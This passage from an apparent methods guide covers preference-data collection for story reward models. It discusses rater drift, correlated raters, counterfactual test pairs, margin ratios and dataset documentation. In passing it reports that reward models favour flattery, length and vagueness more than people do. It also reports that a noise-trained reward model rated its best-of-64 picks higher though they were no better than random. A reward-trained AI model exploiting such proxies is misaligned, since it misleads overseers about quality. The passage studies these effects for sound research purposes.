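Collecting more labels wouldn't remove such a shift if it affected many raters in the same way. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply, so an evenly matched pair splits 53 to 47. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the ideal tuned model would favour that kind of reply by about 3.3 to 1.

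Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in teams of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each team, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but the example shows why a pilot should divide each team among all the arms.

The designer should look for preferences that change during a session, after distressing prompts or among many raters at once. A sudden change among many raters could also come from new guidelines or a new model, so the designer should record when each was introduced, along with each rater's breaks and recent prompts. If preferences stay stable once the analysis accounts for prompt topics, guidelines and models, the hypothesis loses support.

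Agreement statistics alone may miss a shift in preferences. *It's Up to Interpretation* used language models to simulate annotators in different emotional states. The simulated annotators' preferences diverged, but standard measures of agreement couldn't distinguish this from random noise. The result is evidence about the limits of those measures, not about how people's moods affect their ratings.

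### Checking what a reward model learns

Reducing the weight of typicality in the labels may not reduce it as much in the reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that models can rely on surface features much more than people do. They tested pairs of replies that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

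The designer can train a small reward model on the labels from each arm and compare how the models score likely and unlikely stories of equal quality. Kern and colleagues made a similar comparison with tweets, averaging over ten training runs with different random starting points. For stories, the test pairs should use new prompts, and the independent panel should judge the stories' quality, rather than the pilot raters, who may share the preference being tested.

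To make test pairs, a language model can rewrite a story to give it a more conventional plot. Bharadwaj and colleagues then had the model rewrite the result to remove the added feature. They compared the two rewrites so that both replies carried the marks of rewriting. Changing a plot without changing its quality is harder than adding jargon, and the panel may reject many of these pairs.

The comparison should use the margin, the difference between the two stories' scores, as well as how often each model picks the right story. Wu swapped some of the labels before training reward models of two sizes. With 10% swapped, a small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average margin halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at about 33%.

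Since noisy labels shrink every margin, the designer should divide the typicality margin by the margin on pairs with a clearly better story. These invented figures show why:

| Arm | Likely minus unlikely story | Better minus worse story | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Originality wording, noisier labels | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Originality wording, real improvement | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

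The stories in each test pair should also be equally long, because an arm with careless raters could produce a reward model that mostly favours long stories. As Wu swapped more labels, the correlation between the models' scores and story length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were wrong.

The pilot's labels alone are not enough to train a useful reward model, because the pilot has only a few thousand pairs and the texts in most pairs are equal in quality. The designer can add the same public preference data to every arm's training set, so that any differences between the models come from the pilot labels. The results will still be rough, and a null result would be weak evidence that the arms are equivalent.

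As a last step, the designer can use each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 new stories per prompt. The designer can then check whether the originality arms lead to less typical picks, and the panel can judge whether those picks are good, which the reward models' own scores can't show. In a similar test by Wu, a model trained with half its labels swapped gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, although the picks were no better than random ones.

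### What to publish with the dataset

Other researchers rarely see a developer's preference data or how the developer collected it. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model has come with fully open human preference data as of 2026. Kern and colleagues suggest that poor documentation may explain why attempts to recreate two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ran into difficulties.

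A developer who releases the story labels should include:

- the full guidelines, with their examples and the date of every revision
- the exact question and answer options, with screenshots of each screen in each arm
- the time limits, hidden thresholds and pay, and the time taken for each judgment
- every rater's separate labels under a code name, with the order of the pairs and the side each story was on
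- the rules for ties and for excluding raters, with the excluded labels
- the log-likelihoods, the name of the base model and the pilot results, including those for rejected designs

Screenshots show details that affect labels but that a written description can leave out, such as whether raters answered two questions on the same screen. Individual labels let others find mistakes in how the developer combined them. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people discovered only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples.

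Exact timestamps can reveal when a particular person was working. Publishing the session number and the minutes since the session began instead protects raters better and still lets others check for fading. The developer can keep the dates privately to look for changes that affect many raters at once.
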